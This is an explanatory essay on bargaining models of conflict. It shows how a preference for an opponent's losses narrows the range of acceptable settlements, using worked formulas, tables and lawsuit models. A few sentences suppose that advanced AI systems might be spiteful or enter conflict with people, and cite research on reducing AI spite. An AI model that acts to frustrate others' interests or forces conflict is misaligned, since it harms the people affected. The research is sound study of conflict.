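# How spite narrows the room for settlement and makes threats credible

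## Why two sides with something to lose can usually settle

Spite is a preference for another agent's loss for its own sake. A spiteful agent will give up some of its own money, territory or safety to leave another agent worse off, even if it gains nothing later. Two sides in a dispute usually have a reason to settle because both would lose something in a fight, but a side that takes satisfaction in the other's losses has less reason to settle.

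To work out how much spite narrows the room for settlement, we first need an account of disputes between agents without spite. Political scientists' standard account is the bargaining model of conflict, in which two sides either agree on how to divide something they both want or fight over it. Thomas Schelling wrote in 1960 that most conflicts are essentially bargaining situations. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, considers that remark decades ahead of its time. The usual version of the model comes from Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Older theories explained a war by what the victor hoped to gain. According to Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, scholars since Fearon have instead asked why the two sides missed a deal that would have left both better off, and this question now appears in textbooks. Scholars also ask it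 about civil wars, insurgencies and terrorism, and *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* extends it to a possible conflict between people and AI.

### The bargaining range

Two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. If they settle, A gets a share x and B gets the rest, 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, A loses resources worth c_A and B loses resources worth c_B. Both of these conflict costs are greater than zero.

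The costs are measured relative to the value of the prize. A cost of 0.1 means that the fight uses up resources worth a tenth of what is at stake, so the same campaign has a higher cost in a dispute over a fishing ground than in one over a capital city. Fearon says of his own cost terms that they are large when two states see little to gain from beating each other, even if the war would do little damage.

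Each side compares a proposed share with what it can expect from fighting. For A, fighting brings the whole prize with probability p, nothing with probability 1 − p, and the cost in either case:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_A = p − c_A

The same sum for B gives 1 − p − c_B. A therefore accepts any share x of at least p − c_A. B accepts whenever 1 − x is at least 1 − p − c_B, and rearranging that condition gives x ≤ p + c_B. Both sides accept exactly those divisions for which

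p − c_A ≤ x ≤ p + c_B

This is the bargaining range. Its width is (p + c_B) − (p − c_A) = c_A + c_B, or C for short, so the room for settlement equals the amount that the fight would waste. (If one side is so strong that an end of the range would fall below 0 or above 1, the range stops at 0 or 1 and is narrower than C.) The range is never empty because it always includes x = p, which gives each side in peace the share it could expect to win by fighting and spares it the conflict cost.

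Suppose that p = 0.6, c_A = 0.1 and c_B = 0.2, so A is somewhat stronger and loses less by fighting. Fighting is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to B, so A wants at least 0.5 and B will let A have at most 0.8. The range from 0.5 to 0.8 has a width of 0.3.

| A's share (x) | B's share | A's gain over fighting | B's gain over fighting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.4 | A prefers to fight |
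| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | Both accept |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Both accept |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | Both accept |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | B prefers to fight |

The two gains add up to 0.3 in every row because peace saves a fixed amount, and bargaining determines how the two sides divide it. If A can make one final offer, A demands 0.8 and B accepts, because it has nothing to gain by refusing. If B makes the final offer, A gets 0.5.

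Strength moves the range without changing its width. With p at 0.3 and the same costs, the range would run from 0.2 to 0.5. Lake and Wan make the general point that power affects who does better out of a settlement, but not how likely war is. Powell (2006) adds in *War as a Commitment Problem* that, as long as fighting is costly and nobody is hiding anything, the side making the offer would always rather concede enough to avoid a fight, however large the concession. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.9, B would have to hand over 0.8 of the prize and keep only 0.2, but fighting would bring B 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, which is again 0.3 less.

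Fearon needs three assumptions for the result. First, there is some true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Second, neither side has a taste for gambling, so each likes half the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. (If they dislike gambling, the range of acceptable settlements gets wider.) Third, the prize can be divided as finely as the bargainers please. Fearon thinks none of these is especially restrictive, though he allows that Hitler may have had a taste for gambling. In the model, each side is also a single decision-maker and a fight is one decisive event, which real wars often are not.

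### The puzzle, and four ways out of it

Fearon's puzzle is why anyone fights if there is always a settlement that both sides would prefer. Two sides can each expect to gain from a war and still do better by settling. In the base example, fighting is worth 0.5 to A and 0.2 to B, while a settlement at 0.6 gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. Many writers had held that a war breaks out when each side expects to gain more from it than it will lose, but this doesn't explain why the two sides fail to settle.

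Economists met the same difficulty in labour disputes and call it Hicks's paradox. A strike costs the firm and the workers money, so if both could foresee the wage at which it would end, they could agree to that wage on the first day. Fearon notes a close parallel in lawsuits that go to trial. Most disputes do not lead to violence, and Lake and Wan observe that war is rare even between states with real conflicts of interest. That fits the model but gives it only limited support, because states give up little by avoiding war when the quarrel is small.

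Fights do happen, and the literature offers four main reasons why two sides might miss a settlement that both prefer:

- **Private information.** One side knows something about its strength, costs or motives that the other does not, and it has an incentive to bluff, so the other may ask for too much.
- **Inability to commit.** Both sides would accept a division if it were sure to last, but at least one of them will have the chance and the motive to break it.
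- **Indivisible stakes.** The prize goes whole to one side or the other, as a throne does, and neither outcome lies inside the range.
- **Incompatible commitments.** Each side binds itself to a demand before it learns what the other has done, and the two demands add up to more than the prize.

Fearon's list has only the first three, and he puts little weight on indivisible stakes because states can pay each other, link one issue to another, or take turns. In 1870 France and Prussia went to war after a quarrel over which prince should sit on the Spanish throne. They could in principle have alternated kings, but Fearon argues that nobody proposed this because it would have broken too many conventions to be workable at home.

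Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is not a separate cause of fighting. Suppose that A and B in the base example cannot divide the prize. They could still draw lots for it, giving A a 0.6 chance. A would expect 0.6 instead of the 0.5 that fighting offers, and B 0.4 instead of 0.2. But the loser of the draw could refuse to hand over the prize and fight anyway. Powell compares this with arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the ruling binds them. On this view, the obstacle is that the two sides cannot commit to accepting the result. The argument seems right if both sides would regard a lottery as a legitimate way to decide the matter, but people fighting over a holy place may not.

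A first-strike advantage can rule out a stable settlement when neither side can commit not to attack. If A's chance of winning is 0.8 when A attacks first and 0.4 when B does, and war costs A 0.1 and B 0.2, then A will keep the peace only if its share is at least 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. B will keep it only if A's share is at most 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. No division meets both conditions. Both sides would still prefer a peace that gives A 0.6 to a war in which they attacked at the same moment, but A would gain by breaking that peace with a surprise attack. Fearon doubts that the advantage is often this large. He thinks it more plausibly narrows the range of stable settlements, which makes the other causes of war more dangerous.

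Two sides can commit themselves to incompatible demands even when neither hides anything or breaks its word. Schelling imagined two people haggling over a sale by letter, where a signed offer binds its sender before the other has read it. If both sign, the letters cross and no sale is possible. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, survey models of this kind, in which a side tries to make its demand irrevocable and succeeds with probability q. If the downside of trying is small enough, both sides try, and the chance that both succeed and end up at war is q², or one in four when q is one half. Clifton argues in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that this danger would remain even among advanced AI systems that could prove their intentions and keep every promise, because they would sometimes have to commit themselves before knowing what the others had committed to.

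Private information has received the most attention of the four. It is a good explanation of how some fights begin, but a poor one of why others last. Before the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at about even, so their estimated chances of winning added up to well over 1. Japan knew more about both armies but could not share what it knew convincingly or without giving away its plans. Powell doubts that hidden information can explain long wars, since after some years of fighting each side has a fair idea of what the other can do. He also points to 1939, when Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler's aims.

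### An agent that gains from the fight

In all four cases there is a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon wrote that a fight is wasteful unless the parties enjoy fighting for its own sake, "as a consumption good", in which case there may be no such settlement. He set this possibility aside by assuming that both sides' costs of fighting are positive. If A enjoyed the fight itself by an amount worth 0.1, fighting would be worth 0.6 to A instead of 0.5, and the range of settlements both sides prefer would shrink to between 0.6 and 0.8. If the enjoyment were worth 0.4, A would insist on 0.9 while B would still concede no more than 0.8, and they would fight even if they knew everything about each other and neither acted in bad faith.

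Spite is a related but different exception. A spiteful A need not enjoy fighting. It values B's loss, and would be just as pleased if a flood did the same damage. In the base example, B loses 0.2 in resources by fighting. A would ignore that loss without spite, but a spiteful A counts it as a benefit of the fight. As Clifton explains, the harm to the other side partly makes up for what the spiteful agent itself loses in the conflict. Unlike an agent who loves fighting, a spiteful A also minds that a settlement leaves B with something. Spite therefore changes how A values every possible settlement as well as the fight, so subtracting a fixed amount from c_A cannot represent it.

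Clifton thinks it quite unlikely that an agent would lose nothing, by its own standards, from a conflict. Milder spite may be the more practical worry, because it narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept, and bluffs, broken promises and clashing demands do more harm when that range is small. The standard theory doesn't help much with either case. Baliga and Sjöström mention that pride or ideology can leave two sides with no compromise both would accept, but their survey excludes such disputes.

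Anyone analysing a dispute in which one or both sides may be spiteful therefore has some further questions to answer, and each draws on the answers before it:

1. How should one write the preference down, so that a unit of B's loss has a definite worth to A?
2. Which divisions do both sides still like at least as well as fighting?
3. How much spite does it take to leave none?
4. When would a spiteful agent carry out a costly threat after the other side has refused its demand?
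5. How much damage does it then choose to do?
6. Do fights become more frequent once both sides adjust their offers, and once neither can be sure how spiteful the other is?
7. Do people in experiments behave as the model predicts?
8. How much of the analysis carries over to AI systems?

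## Writing spite into an agent's preferences

Spite can mean a general wish to see others suffer, a grudge, or hatred of a particular group. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define it to cover all three in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict involving advanced AI. They call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is "intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences". They note that few people want to do great harm to others in general, while nearly everyone has some wish to punish wrongdoing.

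This determines which motives count as spite but not how strong they are. Predicting whether A will accept an offer requires knowing how much A would give up to make B worse off.

### A price on the other side's loss

Let m_A and m_B be the two material payoffs, meaning what each side gets in resources before any feeling about what the other gets. The simplest way to add spite is to subtract a fixed multiple of B's payoff from A's own:

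U_A = m_A − α·m_B

The multiple α is A's spite weight. When B loses one unit, U_A rises by α, just as if A had gained α units, so A would give up to α of its own units to make B lose one. B's preferences have the same form with a weight β: U_B = m_B − β·m_A.

Suppose α is 0.5 in the base example, where A loses 0.1 by fighting and B loses 0.2. B's loss is worth 0.1 to A, which equals A's own loss. Fighting leaves A with an expected 0.5 and B with 0.2, so U_A = 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, down from 0.5 without spite. A's utility from a settlement at 0.6 falls further, from 0.6 to 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. A therefore preferred this settlement to fighting without spite, but is now indifferent between them. A's preferences depend on how outcomes compare under the same α, not on how the utility of one outcome changes with α.

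An agent with a weight of 0 ignores B's payoff, and one with a negative weight is an altruist. At α = 1, the agent cares only about the difference between the two payoffs. Above 1, it would accept a loss larger than the one it inflicts on B. Economists call preferences negatively interdependent when an agent's utility falls as another's payoff rises.

In *On Hatred*, Klumpp and Mialon (2013) use the same preference on a different scale, with a weight of 1 − λ on an agent's own payoff and −λ on the other's, where λ is between 0 and 1. Dividing both weights by 1 − λ leaves the agent's choices unchanged and gives a spite weight of α = λ/(1 − λ), so λ = 1/3 corresponds to α = 0.5, λ = 1/2 to α = 1 and λ = 2/3 to α = 2. They quote Eldridge Cleaver's remark that the price of hating others is loving oneself less, which matches the falling weight on the agent's own payoff as λ rises. Because only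 the ratio of the two weights affects what the agent does, a rise in λ could equally describe an agent that loves itself as much as before and hates the other more. The exception is λ = 1, where the agent gives its own payoff no weight and would accept any loss to reduce the other's payoff.

In *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, Levine (1998) also sets the weight on a player's own money at 1, but assumes that nobody cares more about the other's payoff than about their own, which keeps α below 1. The working form here has no such limit, because a limit would rule out the most extreme disputes by assumption.

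A linear form is attractive mainly because one number describes the preference. Levine calls linearity a convenient approximation and warns that it would be unsuitable where the stakes are large. A might give up half a unit to inflict B's first unit of loss, but nothing to inflict further losses once B is ruined. In that case α describes A's behaviour only over a limited range.

### What else spite could mean

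International relations scholars have long argued about whether states care how much others gain. Joseph Grieco, writing in the realist tradition in 1988, gave each state a "coefficient of sensitivity to gaps in payoffs", which Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, examines. In the notation used here, Grieco's formula is

U_A = m_A − k·(m_B − m_A) = (1 + k)·m_A − k·m_B

Dividing by 1 + k gives the working form, with α = k/(1 + k). A sensitivity of k = 1 corresponds to a spite weight of α = 0.5, and k = 9 corresponds to α = 0.9. α stays below 1 however large k becomes.

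Lieshout tests the formula on a state that expects 25 units from an arrangement worth 60 to its partner. With k = 0.7, the result is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, and on Lieshout's reading the state signs because this is above zero. Yet Grieco meant to explain why states refuse arrangements that favour their partners. Lieshout also objects that Grieco leaves out what the state would have if it refused. The bargaining model avoids this problem because A compares each settlement with the value of fighting rather than with zero.

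The same formula can also describe a state with no spite. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) treats worry about relative gains as a commitment problem, in which a state fears its partner's gains because the partner cannot commit to not using them to extract more later. Even then, Fearon argues, the worry blocks a deal only if the two cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves their relative bargaining power. Unlike a spiteful state, such a state would stop caring about the gap if its partner could never use the gains as leverage.

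*Negatively Interdependent Preferences* (Ok and Koçkesen, 2000) starts from the idea that people want a better position than their peers, without specifying what counts as status. It adds some standard assumptions about choice and derives the relative income hypothesis, that a person's well-being depends on their standing as well as their consumption. Standing need not be measured as a difference in payoffs. If A cared about the ratio m_A/m_B, then for small losses it would give up as much as 1.5 units per unit of B's loss when the two held 0.6 and 0.4, and as much as 4 when they held 0.8 and 0.2. A ratio also stops making sense once B's payoff reaches zero, which can easily happen in a ruinous fight, so a difference is the safer choice here.

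In *Malicious Litigation* (2016), the economist Brishti Guha treats malice as pleasure in particular losses to the other side. As in the working form, a malicious plaintiff gains a fixed amount for every unit the defendant loses, including any money paid to settle. But a malicious defendant enjoys only the plaintiff's legal costs and does not mind how much the plaintiff receives.

This difference can determine whether a settlement is possible. Suppose that A in the base example values each unit of B's fighting costs at κ = 2, but doesn't care what B keeps in a settlement. Fighting is then worth 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.9 to A, so A demands at least 0.9. B will concede no more than 0.8, so they fight. If A instead has a spite weight of 2 in the working form, fighting is worth 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.1 and a share x is worth x − 2(1 − x) = 3x − 2. A now accepts any share of at least 0.7, so they can settle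 anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8. In the working form, A can also hurt B through a settlement, since whatever A gains comes out of B's share.

Malice about costs alone therefore acts like a taste for fighting, and enough of it on one side can rule out a settlement. Guha finds such a threshold for lawsuits in which the plaintiff would rather go to trial than withdraw. Settlement always fails if the defendant's malice exceeds 1 plus the ratio of the defendant's own legal and expected reputational costs to the plaintiff's legal costs. Macé and colleagues point out that spite also makes winning more rewarding, because the other side ends up with less, an effect that malice about costs leaves out.

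Envy is also narrower than spite because it makes A want B to have less only while A is behind. In the model of the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, people dislike having less than others and, usually to a smaller degree, dislike having more. Collins's *Distribution* rearranges their formula to show the weight that a person puts on the other's payoff. If e is the strength of A's envy, then while A is behind, A puts a weight of 1 + e on its own payoff and −e on B's, which gives a spite weight of e/(1 + e) relative to its own payoff. Once A is ahead, it puts a positive weight on B's payoff.

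In the base example, A has the higher expected payoff if they fight and is never behind in any settlement from 0.5 to 0.8, so envy would give A no ill will to act on, though it would give B some. This depends on what the two sides compare. If A is the poorer country and looks at total wealth instead of shares of the prize, A may be the envious one. *Malice in the Rubinstein bargaining game* (Guha, 2016) also distinguishes malice from envy, using a model where two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie. A malicious player gets some satisfaction from delay because the other player has nothing yet. An envious player dislikes delay as much as anyone, since there is no gap to resent while both have nothing.

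Many people feel no ill will until someone wrongs them. Levine allows for this by letting a player's attitude depend on what the opponent seems to be like. Written with spite weights, A's effective weight becomes

(α + r·β)/(1 + r)

where r, between 0 and 1, measures how far A responds to the other's character. If A has no spite of its own, B's weight is 0.6 and r is 0.5, then A treats B with a weight of 0.3/1.5 = 0.2. A greedy demand can provoke spite in this model because it suggests that a spiteful person made it. Levine adopted the more complicated form because a fixed weight could not explain how people make offers in experiments. The economist Matthew Rabin instead makes the weight depend on whether a player is getting a fair amount, but, as Levine points out, no single notion of fairness suits every game.

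If A becomes spiteful only after a refusal, its preferences change during the bargaining, which doesn't happen with a fixed weight. A may think retaliation a waste of resources before it makes a demand, but want to retaliate once it is refused. The modeller has to decide whether A foresees this change and which of the two preferences guides its opening demand.

| Form | A's spite weight | When it applies |
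|---|---|---|
| Working form | α, of any size | Always |
| Relative gains | k/(1 + k), below 1 | Always |
| Malice about costs | κ on B's fighting costs, 0 on B's share | Only in a fight |
| Envy | e/(1 + e), below 1 | When A has less than B |
| Triggered spite | 0 at first, then positive | After a refusal or a wrong |

### When each dislikes the other's satisfaction

In the working form A wants B to have fewer resources. It might instead want B to be less satisfied, and B might feel the same about A. Each side's utility then depends on the other's:

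U_A = m_A − a·U_B

U_B = m_B − b·U_A

To solve this, put the second equation into the first:

U_A = m_A − a·(m_B − b·U_A) = m_A − a·m_B + ab·U_A

Moving the last term to the left gives (1 − ab)·U_A = m_A − a·m_B, and therefore

U_A = (m_A − a·m_B)/(1 − ab)

If ab is below 1, the divisor is positive and the same for every outcome, so A makes the same choices as in the working form with α = a.

The divisor comes from a chain of reactions. If A gains one unit, B's satisfaction falls by b, which raises A's by ab, which lowers B's again, and so on. A's total gain is 1 + ab + (ab)² + …, which equals 1/(1 − ab) when ab is below 1. If a and b are both 0.5, a gain of one unit raises A's satisfaction by about 1.33.

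At ab = 1, every round is as large as the last, so the sum does not converge. The algebra also fails, because the left side is zero for any U_A. The equations then have no solution unless m_A equals a·m_B, in which case they have infinitely many. When ab is above 1, the equations have a solution again, but it is absurd. If a and b are both 2, for example, U_A is (2m_B − m_A)/3, so an agent meant to be spiteful would prefer to lose its own resources and see B gain.

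Affection can produce the same failure. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, take an example from earlier work by David Pearce and Ted Bergstrom in which each of two people has utility equal to their own payoff plus twice the other's utility. The only solution makes both worse off whenever either payoff rises. Ray and Vohra consider only what they call coherent systems, in which utilities cannot explode and each set of actions leads to exactly one set of utilities. Pearce, Bergstrom and others worked out conditions that guarantee coherence.

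Ray and Vohra prove that, given coherence and some further conditions, even players who hate each other never end up in an equilibrium that all of them could improve on. The theorem requires that other people affect a player only through how well off those people are, so it does not apply to the dispute between A and B, where A's share depends directly on whether B accepts the offer.

Klumpp and Mialon also solve a recursive version, in which each agent divides a total weight of 1 between its own payoff and its hatred of the other's utility. If γ_A and γ_B are the shares that go to hatred, A's spite weight is γ_A(1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_A). When γ_A is 0.5, A's spite weight is 1 if γ_B is 0, but only 0.5 if γ_B is also 0.5, because B then cares less about its own resources and suffers less from losing them. The product of the two agents' spite weights is γ_A·γ_B, which cannot exceed 1.

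The recursive form therefore leaves out some pairs of agents that could well exist. For example, two enemies might each be willing to give up two units of their own resources to make the other lose one. The working form can describe this pair, since each cares about the other's resources and no chain of reactions begins.

### What the weight has to measure

A spite weight is meaningful only if both payoffs are on a common scale. Levine notes that his own coefficient changes with the units and requires utilities that are comparable between people. Suppose a fishing ground is worth $100 million to A and $50 million to B, and each would pay 50 cents to cost the other a dollar. In dollars, A's weight α and B's weight β are both 0.5. Now measure each side's payoff as a fraction of what the prize is worth to it. A tenth of the prize is then $10 million for A and $5 million for B. A would pay $2.5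 million to cost B that tenth, which is 0.025 of the prize's value to A, so α is 0.25. The same calculation for B gives a β of 1. The product of the weights is 0.25 on either scale, so changing the units would not affect a result that depends only on the product. When the stakes are lives or honour, there may be no agreed rate of exchange.

Resources can also be a poor measure of what would frustrate B. An agent that wants to frustrate B may prefer burning a shrine to burning a warehouse that cost twice as much, and the working form does not capture this unless m_B includes what the shrine means to B. In *Malice in pretrial negotiations*, Guha (2019) has each party gain satisfaction from both the other's financial losses and the other's unhappiness at having the case drag on. Counting B's happiness can also be a mistake, since, as Ray and Vohra note, people may envy someone's economic position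 and not the happiness it brings.

The hardest mistake to avoid is taking instrumental punishment for spite. Guha's examples of malicious litigation include a lawsuit between two event-management companies. The head of the sued company said its rival wanted to tie up its resources until it had to leave the business, and the court supported this view. But a company that profits from a competitor's exit has an ordinary commercial reason to do this, so α could be zero. Klumpp and Mialon are similarly cautious about suicide attacks, which fit their model of hatred but might also come from love of a family that will receive money, or from belief in a heavenly reward.

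A motive can still be spite if it arose because it was useful. Levent Koçkesen, Efe Ok and Rajiv Sethi showed that in some games, agents who also care about relative payoffs end up with more resources than those who don't. Macé and colleagues think deterrence probably explains why people are vengeful. But they cite a review suggesting that people don't consciously consider deterrence when they take revenge, and sometimes take it in ways that would deter nobody. Under their definition, someone who wants revenge for its own sake is spiteful, wherever that desire came from.

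Estimating α from behaviour requires cases in which A gives up something to harm B and can expect nothing in return. Levine prefers experiments that match players with a new opponent in every round, so that nobody can gain by punishing an opponent to change how that opponent plays later.

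## Working out which settlements both sides still accept

A spiteful side compares settling with fighting, as any other side does, but it considers both sides' payoffs in each outcome. The working form, U_A = m_A − α·m_B, therefore applies to both the settlement and the fight.

### The new limits

If the two sides settle and A gets a share x, B gets 1 − x. A's utility is

x − α(1 − x) = (1 + α)x − α

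If they fight and A wins, A ends up with 1 − c_A and B with −c_B, which is worth 1 − c_A + α·c_B to A. If A loses, it has −c_A and B has 1 − c_B, which is worth −c_A − α(1 − c_B). Since A wins with probability p, the fight is worth on average

(1 + α)p − α − (c_A − α·c_B)

A accepts the settlement when the first expression is at least as large as the second. The −α cancels, and dividing by 1 + α gives A's minimum:

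x ≥ p − (c_A − α·c_B)/(1 + α)

For B, a settlement is worth 1 − x − βx and the fight is worth 1 − p − c_B − β(p − c_A). The same steps give B's maximum:

x ≤ p + (c_B − β·c_A)/(1 + β)

With α and β both at 0, these are the limits from the model without spite. The width of the range is B's maximum minus A's minimum. The two p terms cancel, which leaves

(c_A − α·c_B)/(1 + α) + (c_B − β·c_A)/(1 + β)

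Over the common denominator (1 + α)(1 + β), the numerator is (1 + β)(c_A − α·c_B) + (1 + α)(c_B − β·c_A). When multiplied out, the terms in α alone and β alone cancel in pairs, and what remains is c_A + c_B − αβ(c_A + c_B). The width is therefore

(1 − αβ)·C/((1 + α)(1 + β))

Strength still moves the range without changing its width, as long as both limits lie between 0 and 1. In the base example, if A's chance of winning were 0.9 and α were 0.5, A would demand at least 0.9. If B had no spite, it would concede up to 1.1, but only 1 is available, so the usable range would be 0.1 wide instead of 0.2.

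### Two effects in one formula

Spite appears twice in A's minimum. In c_A − α·c_B, B's loss offsets A's own, so the fight hurts A less. The divisor is 1 + α because each unit of the prize that A concedes goes to B, which lowers A's utility by 1 for the lost unit and by α for B's gain. A will therefore concede less to avoid a fight with a given net loss.

The second effect works even when there is nothing to offset. Suppose the fight costs A 0.3 and B nothing. Without spite, A would accept 0.3 or more and B would concede up to 0.6. With α at 0.5, the fight still costs A the full 0.3, but A will give up only 0.3/1.5 = 0.2 to avoid it, so its minimum rises to 0.4. The width of the range both sides accept therefore shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2.

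The range of settlements both sides accept shrinks by the same amount in the base example, where B bears most of the cost. This is because a spiteful A accepts a division of the saving C only if its own gain over fighting is at least α times B's gain. Suppose α is 0.5. At a share of 0.55, A gains 0.05 and B gains 0.25. B's gain bothers A by 0.125, which is more than A's own gain, so A refuses. At 0.6, A gains 0.1 and B gains 0.2, and A is just willing to settle.

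A therefore insists on at least a fraction α/(1 + α) of what peace saves, whichever side would have borne the costs. That is a third of the saving when α is 0.5 and half when α is 1. B insists on β/(1 + β) in the same way, so the width can also be written as

C·[1 − α/(1 + α) − β/(1 + β)]

These fractions are Klumpp and Mialon's hatred weights λ, so the range has width C·(1 − λ_A − λ_B) on their scale. Each side's spite shortens the range at its own end by an amount that does not depend on the other side's spite.

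On Klumpp and Mialon's scale, A's minimum is p − [(1 − λ_A)·c_A − λ_A·c_B]. It has no divisor because conceding a unit always lowers A's payoff by exactly one, with 1 − λ_A from losing the unit and λ_A from B's gaining it. Klumpp and Mialon use this in discussing how to deter people who hate. A fine loses some of its force because the hater cares less about money, but a payment from the hater to the victim keeps all of its force. On this scale, the second effect means that A gives less weight to its own conflict costs. A's choices are the same on either scale.

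### Worked values

The table applies the formulas to the base example, in which p = 0.6, c_A = 0.1 and c_B = 0.2. A's net cost of fighting is c_A − α·c_B.

| α | β | A's net cost of fighting | A's minimum | B's maximum | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
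| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

When only A is spiteful, the width is C/(1 + α). Equal increases in α reduce the width by less and less. Raising α from 0 to 0.5 reduces it by 0.1, and raising α from 0.5 to 2 reduces it by another 0.1.

When both sides are equally spiteful, the width simplifies to

C·(1 − α)/(1 + α)

Even modest spite then removes a good deal. If each side would pay 10 cents to cost the other a dollar, 18% of the range is gone. At 20 cents a third of it is gone, at 33 cents half, and at 50 cents two thirds. Two mildly spiteful sides at 0.2 have as little room as a spiteful A at 0.5 facing a B with no spite at all. (These figures hold C fixed; if spite also makes the fight more destructive, the larger C gives back some of the room.)

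Equal spite also leaves the midpoint of the range unchanged. In the base example, the midpoint is 0.65 without spite and still 0.65 when α and β are both 0.5.

### When fighting stops being costly to one side

A settlement at x = p differs from a fight only in the conflict costs. A spiteful A prefers it only as long as its own loss, c_A, is greater than the satisfaction it takes in B's loss, α·c_B. The two are equal at

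α = c_A/c_B

which is 0.5 in the base example. At that point A no longer finds fighting costly on balance, and is indifferent between the fight and a share of 0.6. Above it, A would rather fight than accept the share it could expect to win.

But B still loses 0.2 by fighting and will accept a smaller share to avoid that. If α is 0.5, a settlement that gives A 0.7 is worth 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55 to A, compared with 0.4 for the fight, and it leaves B with 0.3 instead of 0.2. Any settlement that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 is better for both sides than fighting. If α is 1, A counts the fight as a net benefit of 0.1, but both sides still do better with a settlement that gives A between 0.65 and 0.8.

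The threshold is higher for the side that would lose more in a fight. B would need a spite weight of 0.2/0.1 = 2 before it stopped minding the fight, because it would lose 0.2 and could enjoy only A's smaller loss of 0.1. A side that can hurt its opponent with little loss to itself therefore reaches its threshold with fairly mild spite.

This model supports Clifton's claim that spite shrinks the set of outcomes that agents prefer to conflict, because any increase in either spite weight narrows the range. Clifton attributes this to the cost offset. Macé and colleagues add that spite makes victory more rewarding. The gap between winning and losing the prize does grow from 1 to 1 + α, but a larger share in a settlement becomes more valuable by the same factor. The extra reward for winning therefore doesn't make A prefer a fight to a settlement at p, but only makes A less willing to go below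 p to avoid the costs.

### Lawsuits between malicious parties

The closest published results are about lawsuits. In Guha's model of malicious litigation, a plaintiff pays a fee to file a claim for an amount W. The defendant can give in, offer a settlement, or pay a lawyer and defend the case. If the defendant defends, the plaintiff then either withdraws or goes to trial. Both parties know the strength of the case, the costs and each other's malice, so settlement can't fail because one misjudged the other.

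Suppose that a refusal would lead to a trial. Let μ be the plaintiff's malice, l and d the legal costs of the plaintiff and the defendant, and E what a defeat would cost the defendant in reputation. The least that the plaintiff will accept is

pW + [μ(pE + d) − l]/(1 + μ)

With W = 1 and E = 0, this limit equals A's minimum, with μ in place of α, l in place of c_A and d in place of c_B. A defendant without malice will pay up to pW + pE + d. The settlement range therefore has width (l + d + pE)/(1 + μ), which matches the width C/(1 + α) when only A is spiteful. The plaintiff's malice narrows the range but never closes it, so Guha finds that when only the plaintiff is malicious, every case filed is settled before trial. A more malicious plaintiff is more likely to sue and does better in the settlement.

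*Private Information in Two-Dimensions* (Guha and Lavie, 2025) gives an example in which malice halves the range of settlements both sides would accept. The plaintiff expects to win damages of 30, and a trial would cost the plaintiff 30 and the defendant 20. A plaintiff without malice gains nothing from a trial and would accept any positive sum, while the defendant would pay up to 50. If the plaintiff values each dollar the defendant loses as much as a dollar of its own, the trial is worth 50 to it, because the defendant would lose 50. A settlement is worth twice the sum paid, so the plaintiff will accept no less than 25.

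Settlement can fail in Guha's model once the defendant is malicious too. The defendant gains κ for each unit that the plaintiff spends on the trial, which lowers the most it will pay to pW + pE + d − κl. No settlement is possible if

[κ(1 + μ) − 1]·l > pE + d

In one set of figures from the same paper, a plaintiff claims 1,000 and has a 20% chance of winning. Legal costs are 250 for the plaintiff and 200 for the defendant, who also suffers a reputational loss of 100 if beaten. A plaintiff with a malice of 0.5 will accept a minimum of about 107. A defendant without malice will pay up to 420, and one with a malice of 0.5 will pay up to 295. A defendant with a malice of 1.5 will pay no more than 45, which is below the plaintiff's minimum, so the case goes to trial.

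This result is striking because economists usually explain trials by what one party doesn't know about the other. But it depends on the defendant's malice being about legal costs alone, so that the formula for the defendant's maximum has no divisor. If the defendant also minded the plaintiff receiving money, as in the working form, its maximum at a malice of 1.5 would be 200 + (220 − 375)/2.5 = 138. The plaintiff would still accept 107, so the two could settle. Malice on both sides narrows the range in either version, but the amount of malice needed to close it differs.

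Guha finds that when both sides are malicious, a larger proportion of the cases filed go to trial, while the number filed stays the same or falls. Some plaintiffs who would have sued to get a settlement don't file, because they can foresee that none is possible and that a trial isn't worth its cost, but the most malicious still sue.

In the 2019 model, where each party also enjoys the other's frustration at delay, Guha lets the plaintiff make an offer in every period until a fixed trial date. Some cases never settle, and the rest settle either immediately or just before trial. The same pattern holds if the parties take turns making offers or if the trial has no fixed date. Guha and Lavie summarize the two models as showing that malice inhibits settlement and affects its timing under complete information. This holds when both parties are malicious, but in the first model a malicious plaintiff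 facing an ordinary defendant always settles, though on worse terms for the defendant.

### Common mistakes

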